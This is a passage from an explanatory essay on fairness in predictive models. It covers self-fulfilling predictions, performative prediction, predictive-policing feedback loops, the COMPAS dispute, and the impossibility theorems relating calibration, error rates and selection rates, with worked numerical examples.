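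Deaths are much harder to misrecord than insurance claims or arrests. The estimate of distance driven could be wrong, but the difference would disappear only if young men had driven 80% of the miles. Speed or driving at night might explain why more of them die, but the difference would still be real.

Better measurement can also widen the measured gap between groups. When Obermeyer and colleagues replaced cost with illness as the measure, the Black share of the highest-risk patients rose to 26.7%, although only about 12% of the records in the study came from Black patients. Laboratory tests support the finding that Black patients were sicker. Their average HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, was 6.4%, compared with 5.9% for White patients, even though they were nearly three years younger on average.

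In this case accuracy helped Black patients, because patients with high scores got extra care. But a life insurer could use the same blood tests to predict deaths. If its customers resembled these patients, it would charge Black customers more on average, even without knowing anyone's race. Obermeyer and colleagues estimate that the difference in HbA1c between Black and White patients with equal risk scores implies a 30% difference in mortality. A more accurate label would reduce the conflict with anti-discrimination norms at the hospital but could create one at the insurer.

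The lender would face a conflict too. After it switches from postcodes to income, it approves 48% of applicants from A and 72% of those from B. Past injustice may be why A's members earn less, but the lender's predictions would still be correct.

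## How do predictions change the base rates they predict?

A lender's predictions can affect whether its applicants default. A lender that expects an applicant to default may charge her a higher interest rate, and the larger monthly payment makes default more likely. When the lender later updates its statistics, they will partly reflect its earlier decisions.

Predictions can affect statistics by changing what people do or by changing only what gets recorded. A higher interest rate changes borrowers' behaviour, so the actual default rate rises. Police who patrol one neighbourhood more heavily will record more crime there even if its residents commit no more crime than before.

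### A low expectation that comes true

In *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (1993), Coate and Loury built on Arrow's idea that employers' beliefs can create a gap between groups. They worked out how this could happen to two groups, B and W, that start out identical.

Workers in the model first decide whether to acquire a skill, which takes some people more money or effort than others. Employers then fill a better-paid job that only skilled workers can do well. They can't see who has the skill, but they see each worker's group and an imperfect test result. A worker acquires the skill if the money or effort it takes is worth less to her than the value of the job multiplied by how much the skill raises her chance of getting it. Employers require a higher test result from a group if they believe that fewer of its members are skilled. Their belief about the share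 of a group that is skilled is self-confirming when the resulting requirement leads exactly that share to acquire the skill.

A simple version of the model, with invented numbers, uses a test that workers can pass, fail or get an unclear result on. Skilled workers pass 40% of the time and otherwise get an unclear result. Unskilled workers fail 80% of the time and otherwise get an unclear result. The job is worth £10,000 to a worker, and the cost of acquiring the skill varies between workers, spread evenly from zero to £10,000 in both groups. An employer gains £1,000 by hiring a skilled worker and loses £3,000 by hiring an unskilled one, so it needs to be at least 75% sure that a worker is skilled. It hires everyone who passes, rejects everyone who fails, and has to make a judgement only about workers with unclear results.

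Suppose employers believe 80% of W are skilled. Among 1,000 members of W, they would expect unclear results from 480 skilled workers and 40 unskilled ones. About 92% of these are skilled, so employers hire them all. If employers believe only 40% of B are skilled, they would expect unclear results from 240 skilled and 120 unskilled workers among 1,000 members of B. Only 67% of these are skilled, so employers reject them all.

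| | Group W | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Employers' belief about the share who are skilled | 80% | 40% |
| Decision on unclear results | hire | reject |
| Chance of the job for a skilled worker | 100% | 40% |
| Chance of the job for an unskilled worker | 20% | 0% |
| Value of having the skill | £8,000 | £4,000 |
| Share of workers who invest | 80% | 40% |

Both beliefs turn out to be correct. If employers start with any belief above 50%, they hire people with unclear results, and the belief settles at 80%. If they start below 50%, it settles at 40%. Two identical groups can therefore end up at 80% and 40% because employers once held different beliefs about them.

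Telling employers the true averages, as Bohren and colleagues did, would change nothing here, because these employers already know them. The employers would be wrong only if they thought members of group B were naturally less capable. Coate and Loury consider this mistake an important part of how stereotypes work, but their result doesn't depend on it.

The low belief is also bad for employers, who earn £160,000 from every 1,000 members of B, compared with £680,000 from every 1,000 members of W. But no employer can fix this alone. Workers choose whether to invest before they know which employer they will meet, so one firm with a more generous standard would barely affect their choice. It would also lose an average of £333 on each member of B it hired with an unclear result. An employer that promotes its own staff is in a better position, since it could try a different standard and see whether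 more staff acquired the skill.

The model shows that accurate stereotypes can be self-fulfilling, but not that real ones usually are. The result also depends on the numbers chosen. If an unskilled hire cost the employer only £1,000, the employer would need to be just 50% sure that an applicant was skilled. It would then hire members of B with unclear results, more of them would invest in skills, and the employer's low belief about B could not last.

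### What happened to French cashiers

The best field evidence concerns how people perform at work, not whether they acquire skills. Glover, Pallais and Pariente (2017), in *Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, studied 204 new cashiers at 34 branches of a French supermarket chain. The cashiers worked under different managers on different days. A computer program set their shifts without regard to their preferences, so who worked with whom was close to random.

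Glover and colleagues classed the 28% of cashiers with North African or Sub-Saharan African names as minority workers. They measured managers' bias with an implicit association test, which timed managers as they sorted names and other words to either side of a screen. Managers counted as biased if they sorted faster when North African names shared a side with words such as "incompetent" than when French names did.

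Minority cashiers did worse on days when the program assigned them to more biased managers. For each standard deviation increase in a manager's bias, their absence rate rose by about 1 percentage point, compared with an average absence rate of 1.6% for all cashiers. They also scanned 0.28 fewer items per minute, compared with an average of 18.5, and took 1.2 seconds longer between customers. Glover and colleagues measured these changes relative to other cashiers, so they can't be explained just by biased managers being worse at managing everyone.

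The biased managers don't seem to have been openly hostile. In a later survey, minority cashiers did not report that these managers disliked them, and said the managers gave them less of the unpleasant cleaning work. But the cashiers were less likely to remember the biased managers. Glover and colleagues think that these managers spoke to minority cashiers less, and that the cashiers made less effort as a result.

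None of this would have shown in the chain's overall statistics, because minority and majority cashiers performed about equally well on average. But under unbiased managers, minority cashiers served 9% more customers than majority cashiers. A plausible explanation is that the chain expected less from minority applicants and so set a higher standard for hiring them, and that biased managers then brought the performance of those hired down to the average.

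This supports one step in Coate and Loury's argument, that an employer's low expectations of workers can worsen their performance. The study doesn't test whether workers invest less in skills when they expect rejection. The test of bias is also noisy, and managers took it an average of 17 months after the period studied. Noise probably makes the estimates too small, but Glover and colleagues can't fully rule out that some managers became biased because minority staff had worked badly for them.

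### Retraining a model on data it has changed

Companies often retrain their models when the data changes. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies the results of this retraining when the model itself causes the change. A **performative prediction** is one whose use changes the distribution of the outcomes it predicts. The paper describes this effect with a **distribution map**, D(θ), which gives the data that would result from using a model with settings θ. Ordinary machine learning assumes that D(θ) is the same for every θ.

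Suppose a bank charges borrowers more when it predicts a higher risk, and each percentage point of predicted risk adds a quarter of a point to their real risk. If the bank charged nothing extra for risk, 15% would default. The default rate is then

actual rate = 15% + 0.25 × predicted rate

The bank's first model is trained on old data and predicts a 15% default rate. Once the bank uses it, 18.75% default. A retrained model predicts 18.75%, and once the bank uses that one, 19.7% default. With further retraining, the rate soon settles at 20%, where the prediction matches the outcome.

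At that point the model has **performative stability**, which means that it is the best model for the data its own use produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged. A model has **performative optimality** if it has the smallest error of all possible models when each is judged on the data its own use would produce. In this example, the two conditions are met by very different models.

With a prediction of 20%, the average squared error is 0.160. If the bank instead predicted 5%, it would charge less, and 16.25% of borrowers would default. That prediction would be much too low, but the average squared error would fall to 0.149, the lowest possible, because rarer defaults are easier to predict. The stable model is perfectly calibrated but still a bad one to deploy, because it causes about 38 more defaults per 1,000 borrowers than the badly calibrated alternative.

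The optimal model can be worse for the people it describes. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a model predicts the flip of a biased coin, and its prediction adds to the bias. Suppose the coin would land heads 62% of the time without any prediction, and each point by which the prediction exceeds 50% adds a quarter of a point. The stable model correctly predicts 66%. The optimal model predicts 74%, which raises the actual share to 68%. Its error is still lower than the stable model's, because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. If heads stood for default, minimising the error would mean pushing more people into default. Performative optimality measures only the predictor's error, so the harm to borrowers has to be counted separately.

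Perdomo and colleagues also prove when repeated retraining will reach a stable model. Their condition is

ε < γ / β

Here ε is the sensitivity of the data, the most that the distribution can shift for each unit of change in the model. The size of a shift depends on how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. The other two numbers describe the loss, which is the penalty for errors that training minimises. Strong convexity, γ, is a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves, and smoothness, β, is an upper limit on how fast its slope can change. If the condition holds, each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ.

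For squared error in the bank example, γ and β are both 2, so the condition is that ε is below 1. Since ε is 0.25, each round removes at least three-quarters of the remaining distance. The prediction starts 5 points from the stable value, then is 1.25 points away, then about 0.3. If each point of predicted risk added more than a point of real risk, retraining would move the prediction further away each time until it reached a limit. The proof also requires the loss to be smooth and strongly convex, and Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail if either requirement is not met.

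A further theorem shows that every stable model is close to every optimal one when predictions have only a weak effect on outcomes. This is reassuring for a bank that wants small errors, but not necessarily for its borrowers, since neither kind of model is chosen for its effect on their welfare.

Real decisions often violate the condition because they use thresholds. In the hiring example, a change in employers' belief from 49% to 51% would raise the share of B that invests from 40% to 80%. That jump allows two different stable beliefs, however gradually the rest of the system responds, and the employers' initial belief determines which one they reach. Recent theory has focused on this problem. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that most earlier proofs assume the data change gradually with the model, while jumps are common in practice and can quickly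 destabilise retraining. A survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), confirms that in general neither stability nor optimality implies the other.

These results are mathematical and don't show how strongly any real bank's predictions affect defaults. Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on a real credit dataset, but they simulated how applicants would respond. They assumed that applicants would change details such as their number of open credit lines to get a better score, and that these changes would not affect whether they defaulted.

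### When patrols decide what the police record

Predictive policing can create a feedback loop even if nobody's behaviour changes. PredPol, a program that police in Los Angeles and other US cities have used, uses a method adapted from earthquake research. It treats each recorded crime as making further crimes nearby more likely for a while, like aftershocks. The police send officers to the places with the highest predictions, and what they find there is added to the data.

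Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated this process in 2016 with drug crime in Oakland, California. According to Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, they used police records from 2010 and a public version of PredPol's algorithm to predict where crime would occur in 2011. They compared the predictions with a map of estimated drug use based on the census and a national survey. The Markup (2021) reports that the program would have disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods. When Lum and Isaac assumed that the police found additional crime wherever the program sent them, it recommended the same places more and more strongly.

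One objection is that people may not use drugs where they live, so the map of drug use could be wrong. Lum and Isaac's organisation, the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), replies in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that about 65% of the incidents involved possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. It adds that the loop doesn't depend on the map, because the program would make even representative data unrepresentative by determining where officers look.

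Ensign, Friedler and colleagues proved a version of this claim in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017). In their model, one officer chooses which of two areas to visit each day by drawing a ball from an urn, with red balls for one area and black balls for the other. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. The officer always finds crime at the visited area's true rate, so the police record of each visit is unbiased.

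If the two areas have equal crime rates, the officer never learns this, and each area's long-run share of visits depends on chance and on the balls in the urn at the start. If crime rates are 10% in one area and 11% in the other, the second area eventually gets all the visits.

A simplified calculation shows why a one-point difference matters so much. Suppose a police force makes 1,000 patrols a month, starting with an even split and then dividing them each month in proportion to the crimes it recorded the month before.

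| Month | Patrols in the 11% area | Crimes recorded there | Crimes recorded in the 10% area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 55 | 50 |
| 2 | 524 | 58 | 48 |
| 13 | 758 | 83 | 24 |
| 25 | 908 | 100 | 9 |
| 49 | 990 | 109 | 1 |

If the force allocated patrols in proportion to actual crime, the 11% area would always get 524 of the 1,000. But the area has more patrols, and each one records slightly more crime than a patrol in the other area. Each month the force treats the combined effect as a difference in actual crime. In month 25 it records 11 times as much crime in the 11% area as in the other. Every recorded crime really happened, but the records overstate the difference between the areas.

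Checking the forecast against new records would not reveal the problem. In month 25 the force sends 91% of its patrols to the 11% area, and 92% of the crimes it records are there. An evaluator with only these records would conclude that the force had predicted crime very well.

Ensign and colleagues correct the data by discarding a larger share of the crimes found in places the police visit often. The chance of discarding a crime equals its area's share of patrols. In month 13 of the example, the force would keep about 24% of the 83 crimes from the 11% area and 76% of the 24 from the 10% area. That leaves about 20 and 18, close to the true ratio of 11 to 10, so the next month's patrols would return to the right split.

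They also tried the urn on Lum and Isaac's Oakland data, comparing the two neighbourhoods with the most recorded incidents. Estimated drug crime would justify sending 56.7% of patrols to the busier one, but in the urn model all of them ended up there. With the correction, patrols appeared to settle at the right level. In simulations of PredPol, the uncorrected predictions varied widely from run to run, while the corrected ones stayed near the true ratio but remained noisy.

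Crimes that residents report can weaken the loop, because the police learn of them wherever the patrols are. If the police gave reported and discovered crimes equal weight, Ensign and colleagues' formula implies that the busier Oakland neighbourhood would get about 60% of patrols, which is still too many but much closer to 56.7% than to 100%. Loops are therefore likely to be stronger for drug possession, which people rarely report, than for burglary. Reported crimes seemed to help less with PredPol than with the urn, and PredPol remained prone to runaway feedback in the simulations even when many crimes were reported.

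The correction is also limited because it assumes that officers discover crime, and residents report it, at the same rate as it occurs. If officers searched people more aggressively in one area, they would find more crime there per patrol, and adjusting for the number of patrols would not remove that error. Similarly, even a perfectly stable record of arrests can misstate who reoffends.

So far, the case for runaway loops in policing rests mainly on simulations. Lum and Isaac did not use any predictions that a police force had acted on. The Markup says there have been few independent empirical reviews of predictive policing software because the companies have not released their raw data. Ensign and colleagues show that certain ways of collecting and using data lead to a loop, which is a good reason to look for one, but their model can't measure how far a loop has shifted patrols in any real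 city.

### Predictions that lower the rate

Some predictions make the predicted event less likely. Perdomo and colleagues mention that the police may deter crime by patrolling places where a high crime rate is forecast. A street that the police correctly identify as a target for burglars may then have no burglaries, and the forecast will look like a false alarm.

Retraining a model on outcomes that its predictions influenced can be harmful. The hospital algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied selected patients for extra care. If that care prevents emergencies, a model trained on the patients' later records could rate similar patients as low risk and stop recommending the care that prevented the emergencies.

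Perdomo and colleagues give an extreme example in which an event never happens if the model predicts a probability of at least one half, and always happens if it predicts less. Retraining would make the prediction switch forever between 0 and 1, and no stable model exists. The prediction with the smallest error is one half, even though the event then never happens.

Extra patrols can also reduce crime while increasing recorded crime. Suppose 100 crimes occur in an area and the police normally record 30% of them. If extra patrols reduce crimes to 90 but lead the police to record half of them, recorded crime rises from 30 to 45. Someone who sees only the records would think that crime had risen by 50% when it had fallen by 10%.

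### When fairness rules help or harm later

Rules meant to make decisions fairer can also change base rates. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu et al., 2018) studies how two such rules affect a group's average credit score when a bank uses them to decide whom to lend to. One rule, often called demographic parity, requires equal approval rates for both groups. The other requires equal approval rates only among the people in each group who would repay. Either rule can raise a group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it.

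This is possible because a loan can damage a borrower's credit. Suppose repaying a loan raises someone's score by 50 points and defaulting lowers it by 100. A loan then raises the borrower's expected score only if the risk of default is below one third. The bank in the earlier lending example would refuse anyone whose risk was above 25%.

- A refused applicant with a 30% risk would gain 5 points on average from a loan (0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 100).
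- A refused applicant with a 60% risk would lose 40 points on average (0.4 × 50 − 0.6 × 100).

A fairness rule that leads the bank to lend to more people with a 30% risk of default will help the group's scores. If the bank also has to lend to people with a 60% risk, the losses can outweigh the gains, and the group may end up with worse credit than before. The effect depends on how many people are near the bank's threshold, which isn't part of the rule.

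Liu and colleagues find that error in the bank's measurements narrows the range of cases in which the fairness rules cause a decline. One possible reason is that a bank that underestimates a group refuses many people who would have repaid, and a fairness rule then leads it to lend to some of them.

A bank could also make improving the disadvantaged group's scores its direct aim. Liu and colleagues discuss this approach, and *The Long Arc of Fairness* (2022) proposes it as a remedy. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) develops a related method, which trains a model to be as accurate as possible while keeping a measure of its later effects within set limits. Both approaches need a good estimate of how a decision later affects people, which most lenders would find much harder to obtain than an approval rate. Liu and colleagues analyse only one round of lending, and they expect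 that over longer periods the wider economy might matter more than the bank's policy.

Coate and Loury found a similar risk in employment. In the hiring example, suppose B makes up less than about 19% of the workforce and a law requires employers to hire 84% of B, the same share as of W. The cheapest way for employers to comply is to keep hiring W as before and lower the standard for B. Since they believe that only 40% of B are skilled, they have to hire everyone in B with an unclear test result and two-thirds of those who fail. But members of B have less reason to acquire the skill if they can fail the test and still get the job. The share who acquire it falls to about 27% in the next round and eventually settles at 20%, half the original share. Employers then hire both groups at the same rate and correctly believe that members of B are less likely to be skilled.

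A rule requiring employers to treat equal test results equally would have the opposite effect. Employers would hire members of B with unclear results and reject those who failed. The skill would be worth £8,000 to members of B, and 80% of them would acquire it. Employers would then keep treating the groups alike even if the government repealed the rule. Coate and Loury think a government could seldom enforce such a rule, because it would need to see everything that employers use to judge applicants. They suggest rewarding disadvantaged workers directly when they advance, which would increase the incentive to acquire skills without lowering the standard.

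The bad outcome is not inevitable. Coate and Loury also identify conditions under which a hiring quota always eliminates the stereotype, for example when the test reveals little about whether a worker invested. In laboratory experiments, Dianat, Echenique and Yariv (2018), in *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab*, found that subsidies for hiring workers from the disadvantaged group practically eliminated the discrimination the researchers had induced. But a subsidy is a different policy from a quota, and its success while in force doesn't show whether the gains would survive without it, which is Coate and Loury's main question.

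### Was the prediction accurate?

Someone who treats a group worse often defends the decision by saying the prediction was accurate. In the policing example, this defence fails on the facts because the force accurately predicted its own records, but those records greatly exaggerated the difference in crime between the two areas. To defend its patrols, the force would need evidence that does not depend on where it sent them, such as a survey of victims.

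The defence is harder to reject when a prediction changes behaviour. Employers who believe that 40% of B are skilled are right, and so is the bank that predicts 20% defaults. But their accuracy doesn't show that they only observed an existing difference. If all employers had believed that 80% of B were skilled and acted on it, that belief would have been just as accurate. To justify the whole policy, the employers and the bank would have to compare its results with those of other policies, which they can't do using data collected under the current one. A bank could learn more by charging a random sample of risky borrowers the ordinary rate and seeing how many default.

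The strength of the defence also depends on who offers it. A small employer can't change how many members of B acquire the skill, so it has to take the 40% as given, and ignoring that figure costs it £333 for each member of B it hires with an unclear result. A government, or a company whose software screens applicants for most of a city's employers, has much more influence over the figure and can't so easily take it as given.

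## Why can a calibrated score not also have equal error rates?

A score can be calibrated and based on undisputed records while its mistakes still fall more heavily on one group than another. A public dispute about this began in 2016 over COMPAS, a commercial tool that many US courts use in deciding bail, sentences and parole. COMPAS rates each defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10, using answers to a questionnaire but not the defendant's race.

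### The COMPAS dispute

The news organisation ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, from 2013 and 2014, and looked up who was arrested again within two years. The table uses the counts in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. A flag is a score of 5 or more, which COMPAS labels medium or high risk, and "reoffended" means a new arrest.

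| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| PPV | 63% | 59% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |

COMPAS had flagged 45% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend, nearly twice the share for white defendants. It had failed to flag 48% of the white defendants who did reoffend, compared with 28% of the Black defendants who did. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants. It had counted scores of 5 or more as flags, a threshold some critics thought was too low. When it counted only scores of 8 or more, the false positive rate for Black defendants was three times the rate for white defendants.

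In equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, Northpointe, the developer of COMPAS, "unequivocally rejects" the charge of racial bias. It argued that a flag meant much the same for both races, since 63% of flagged Black defendants and 59% of flagged white defendants reoffended. Other researchers found that COMPAS was also roughly calibrated. Its scores are rankings, not probabilities, so calibration here means that people with the same score reoffended at about the same rate whatever their race.

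ProPublica's and Northpointe's figures were both correct. COMPAS wrongly flagged 805 Black defendants, who were 45% of the 1,795 Black defendants who did not reoffend (ProPublica's measure) and 37% of the 2,174 Black defendants it flagged (Northpointe's measure). The equivalent figures for white defendants are 23% and 41%. COMPAS looks much worse for Black defendants on ProPublica's measure and slightly worse for white defendants on Northpointe's.

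### Why the error rates differ

The bank in the earlier lending example, which refuses every high scorer, has the same problem.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 300 of 1,000, or 30% | 200 of 1,000, or 20% |
| PPV | 240 of 400, or 60% | 120 of 200, or 60% |
| False positive rate | 160 of 700, or 22.9% | 80 of 800, or 10% |
| False negative rate | 60 of 300, or 20% | 80 of 200, or 40% |

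Applicants who would repay are more than twice as likely to be refused if they belong to A rather than B, and applicants who would default are twice as likely to get a loan if they belong to B rather than A.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that such gaps follow from a simple identity. Take a group in which a share *p* has the outcome. The model flags a share 1 − FNR of these people, where FNR is the false negative rate, so correct flags go to p × (1 − FNR) of the whole group. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. With a PPV of 60%, for example, there are two wrong flags for every three correct ones. Multiplying these gives the share of the group that the model wrongly flags. The false positive rate (FPR) counts the same people out of those without the outcome, who make up 1 − p of the group, so the last step is to divide by 1 −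 p:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The bank's figures fit:

- Group A: 0.3/0.7 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.8 = 0.229
- Group B: 0.2/0.8 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.6 = 0.100

If two groups have the same PPV and the same false negative rate, the last two factors are the same for both groups. Their false positive rates must then be proportional to p/(1 − p), the odds of the outcome. The odds of default are 0.43 in A and 0.25 in B, so A's false positive rate would have to be 1.7 times B's.

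The bank can only choose which measure differs between the groups. If it refused 300 of A's high scorers, picked at random, and lent to the other 100, both groups would have a PPV of 60% and a false negative rate of 40%, but the false positive rate would be 17.1% in A and 10% in B. If it refused only 175 of them, the false positive rate would be 10% in both groups, but the bank would miss 65% of A's defaulters. For COMPAS, Chouldechova estimates that equalising false positive rates in this way would mean missing about 70% of Black reoffenders, compared with 28% now. She thinks it may sometimes be better to let the PPV differ, which a court could do by using a different threshold for each group.

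The identity guarantees some gap but does not determine its size. The false positive rate for Black defendants was 1.9 times the rate for white defendants. The difference in base rates multiplies the ratio by 1.6 and the difference in false negative rates multiplies it by 1.4, while the slightly higher PPV for Black defendants reduces it by about 15%. A better predictor would also have smaller gaps. If the bank had a PPV of 90% and a false negative rate of 20% in both groups, its false positive rates would be 3.8% in A and 2.2% in B. A's rate would still be 1.7 times B's, but the difference would harm far fewer people.

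Longer criminal records do not explain the whole gap in COMPAS either. Chouldechova finds that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of being flagged were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, and still 1.7 times as high after adjusting for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge.

Chouldechova shows that when a flag leads to a harsher penalty, non-reoffenders in the group with the higher false positive rate are penalized more on average than non-reoffenders in the other group. The difference is the extra penalty for a flag multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If a flag added a year in jail, Black defendants who did not reoffend would serve an average of 2.6 months more than white defendants who did not reoffend.

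### The theorem for scores

Chouldechova's identity applies to flags, but a judge or loan officer may see the score itself. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They considered three conditions:

- The score is calibrated in each group.
- People without the outcome have the same average score in both groups.
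- People with the outcome have the same average score in both groups.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can meet three conditions at once only if the groups have equal base rates or the prediction is perfect. The first condition is calibration within each group. The other two, which correspond to equal error rates, require the average score to be the same across groups among people who have the outcome, and also among people who do not.

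The proof is short. Let *x* be the average score of people without the outcome and *y* the average score of people with it. Since each calibrated score matches the share of people who have the outcome, a group's average score has to equal its base rate:

(1 − p)x + py = p

If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups, the lending example gives 0.7x + 0.3y = 0.3 for A and 0.8x + 0.2y = 0.2 for B. Subtracting B's equation from A's gives 0.1(y − x) = 0.1, so y − x = 1. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so *y* must be 1 and *x* must be 0. This means everyone who will default scores 1 and everyone else scores 0, which is perfect prediction. The same subtraction works for any two different base rates. If the base rates are equal, the two equations are identical and *x* and *y* can take many values.

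Calibration requires the bank's average score for A to be 10 points higher than for B. In B, defaulters have an average score of 40% and people who repay have an average of 15%. If each of these averages were the same in A, the extra defaulters would raise A's overall average by only 2.5 points (10% of the 25-point difference). The other 7.5 points have to come from giving members of A higher scores than members of B with the same outcome. In A, defaulters average 50% and people who repay average 21.4%. The bank cannot tell in advance who will default, so the higher risk in A also raises the scores of people who repay.

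When groups have equal base rates, a score can meet all three conditions, but it may not. A bank could meet them by giving every applicant the same score, but that would be useless for choosing between applicants. A score that predicts default less accurately for women than for men could fail to meet them, even if women and men default equally often.

The theorem also allows a calibrated score to have equal error rates at one particular threshold. Suppose the bank had different information, and gave 250 members of A a score of 72% and the other 750 a score of 16%. In B, 200 people score 60% and 800 score 10%. If these scores are calibrated, 300 members of A and 200 members of B default, as before. With a threshold of 50%, the false positive rate is 10% and the false negative rate is 40% in both groups. But the PPV is 72% in A and 60% in B, which illustrates Chouldechova's point that a calibrated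 score need not have equal PPV. If the bank raised the threshold to 65%, it would refuse a quarter of A and nobody in B. An imperfect calibrated score can't have equal error rates at every threshold when base rates differ, because defaulters would then have the same average score in both groups, and so would non-defaulters, which the theorem rules out.

### What the theorems take for granted

These results show only that certain statistics cannot all be equal at once, though they are sometimes described as proof that fairness is impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Green and Hu, who say that calling this an impossibility of fairness is "mistaking the map for the territory". A lender could be perfectly fair if fairness required only one of the conditions, or none of them. Kleinberg and colleagues do not recommend which condition to give up, and their proof could not support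 a recommendation, because it gives none of the three priority.

Their theorem applies to human judgement as much as to software. A judge could estimate risk without a computer, and her estimates could be calibrated for both races. Unless she could foresee everyone's behaviour or the base rates were equal, her average estimate would still be higher for one race's non-reoffenders than for the other's, or higher for one race's reoffenders than for the other's. Abandoning COMPAS would therefore not remove the conflict, although a judge might balance the conditions differently. An auditor who finds unequal error rates in a calibrated tool needs to know how large a gap the base rates make unavoidable before treating the whole gap as a defect.

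The theorems also take the base rates as given. In the earlier example of label bias, both groups reoffended at the same rate, but the police rearrested more of one group than of the other. The theorem rules out meeting all three conditions for rearrest, but not for reoffending, because the base rates of reoffending are equal. Chouldechova raises the same concern about COMPAS, citing FBI figures from 2015 that show police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Some of the people ProPublica counted as not reoffending may therefore have reoffended without getting caught.

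ProPublica's base rates were also wrong. According to *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), an error in building the dataset raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. This had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, because each is calculated among people with the same outcome, but PPV depends on the mix of outcomes. If ProPublica's overall false positive rate of 32% and false negative rate of 37% stayed the same after the correction, Chouldechova's identity implies that the overall PPV would fall from 61% to about 52%. A flag was therefore less reliable than either side's figures suggested, even if it was about equally reliable for both races. The identity holds for both the wrong and the corrected counts, so checking it would not have revealed the mistake.

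### When the conditions hold only roughly

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of their theorem, which matters because a court might accept error rates that are nearly equal. If a score comes close to meeting all three conditions, then either the base rates are close to equal or the prediction is close to perfect.

How much this matters depends on how far apart the base rates are. In the lending example, members of A had to score an average of 7.5 points more than members of B with the same outcome. If the base rates were 30% and 29%, the average difference with a calibrated score would be less than one point. Few people would notice that gap, and an auditor would need a very large sample to measure it.

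### Equal error rates and equal selection

Another common demand is demographic parity, also called statistical parity, which requires equal selection rates across groups. It conflicts with calibration when base rates differ, because calibrated scores must average to each group's base rate, 30% in A and 20% in B. Kleinberg and colleagues noted this in 2016. They also showed that equal average scores across groups conflict with the two conditions that compare people with the same outcome.

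Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) prove in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* that yes-or-no decisions can have both equal selection rates and equal error rates across groups in only two cases. Either the groups have equal base rates, or the model selects people with the outcome no more often than people without it, which makes it no better than picking names at random.

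Their proof uses nearly the same subtraction as the theorem for scores. If two groups have equal error rates, the gap between the shares selected equals the gap in base rates multiplied by a measure of how well the model separates people. This measure is the share of people with the outcome whom the model selects, minus the share of people without the outcome whom it selects. The groups are selected at equal rates only if the base rates are equal or the model doesn't separate people at all. Calibration requires the gap in average scores to equal the gap in base rates. But when base rates differ, the gap in average scores is too small if the score is imperfect and people with the same outcome have the same average score in both groups.

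Bargh and colleagues illustrate the result with a bank that selects mortgage applications for closer review, where the outcome is whether the applicant repays on time. The applicants are 6,000 experienced workers, 33% of whom repay on time, and 2,000 young workers, 10% of whom do.

| | Experienced workers selected | Young workers selected | Selected among those who repay (experienced / young) | Selected among those who don't (experienced / young) |
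|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 30% | 30% | 30% / 30% | 30% / 30% |
| Equal error rates | 43% | 34% | 70% / 70% | 30% / 30% |
| Equal selection | 30% | 30% | 70% / 70% | 10% / 26% |

Random selection passes every test but does not help the bank. The model with equal error rates selects more of the experienced workers. Equal selection rates lead the other model to select more young workers who will not repay.

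Bargh and colleagues describe a framework from the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights for assessing profiling. It requires a check on whether each group's share of the people selected matches its share of the population, which they show is equivalent to selecting every group at the same rate. They recommend comparing base rates before relying on this check, because equal selection rates can conceal unequal error rates. That will often be hard. As they point out, organisations use equal selection partly because they can do so without knowing anyone's true outcome, but they need true outcomes to calculate base rates.

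### The Pokémon theorem

*The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) combines these conflicts in one result about three conditions: a score has the same distribution in both groups, it has the same distribution in both groups among people with the same outcome, and each score means the same risk in both groups. The paper proves that when base rates differ, an imperfect score with any predictive value can meet at most one of these conditions. Earlier researchers had found most of these conflicts, but this result also covers scores that are not probabilities, such as those of COMPAS.

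They also calculate the least unfairness a useful decision rule can have. The gap in selection rates plus the larger of the two gaps in error rates must be at least the gap in base rates multiplied by the same measure of separation as before. In the lending example, the bank refuses 80% of A's defaulters and 22.9% of those in A who would repay, a difference of 57 points. The base rates are 10 points apart, so the gaps must add up to at least 5.7 points. They add up to 40, which is more than the difference in base rates alone requires of a bank that wants useful predictions.

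According to the theorem that gives the paper its name, passing a finite list of fairness tests cannot show that two groups are alike in every respect that another test could measure. Each test compares an average between the groups, such as the share of people a model approves. If the groups' data differ at all, there is always another comparison on which they differ. Unlike the earlier theorems, this one holds even when base rates are equal.

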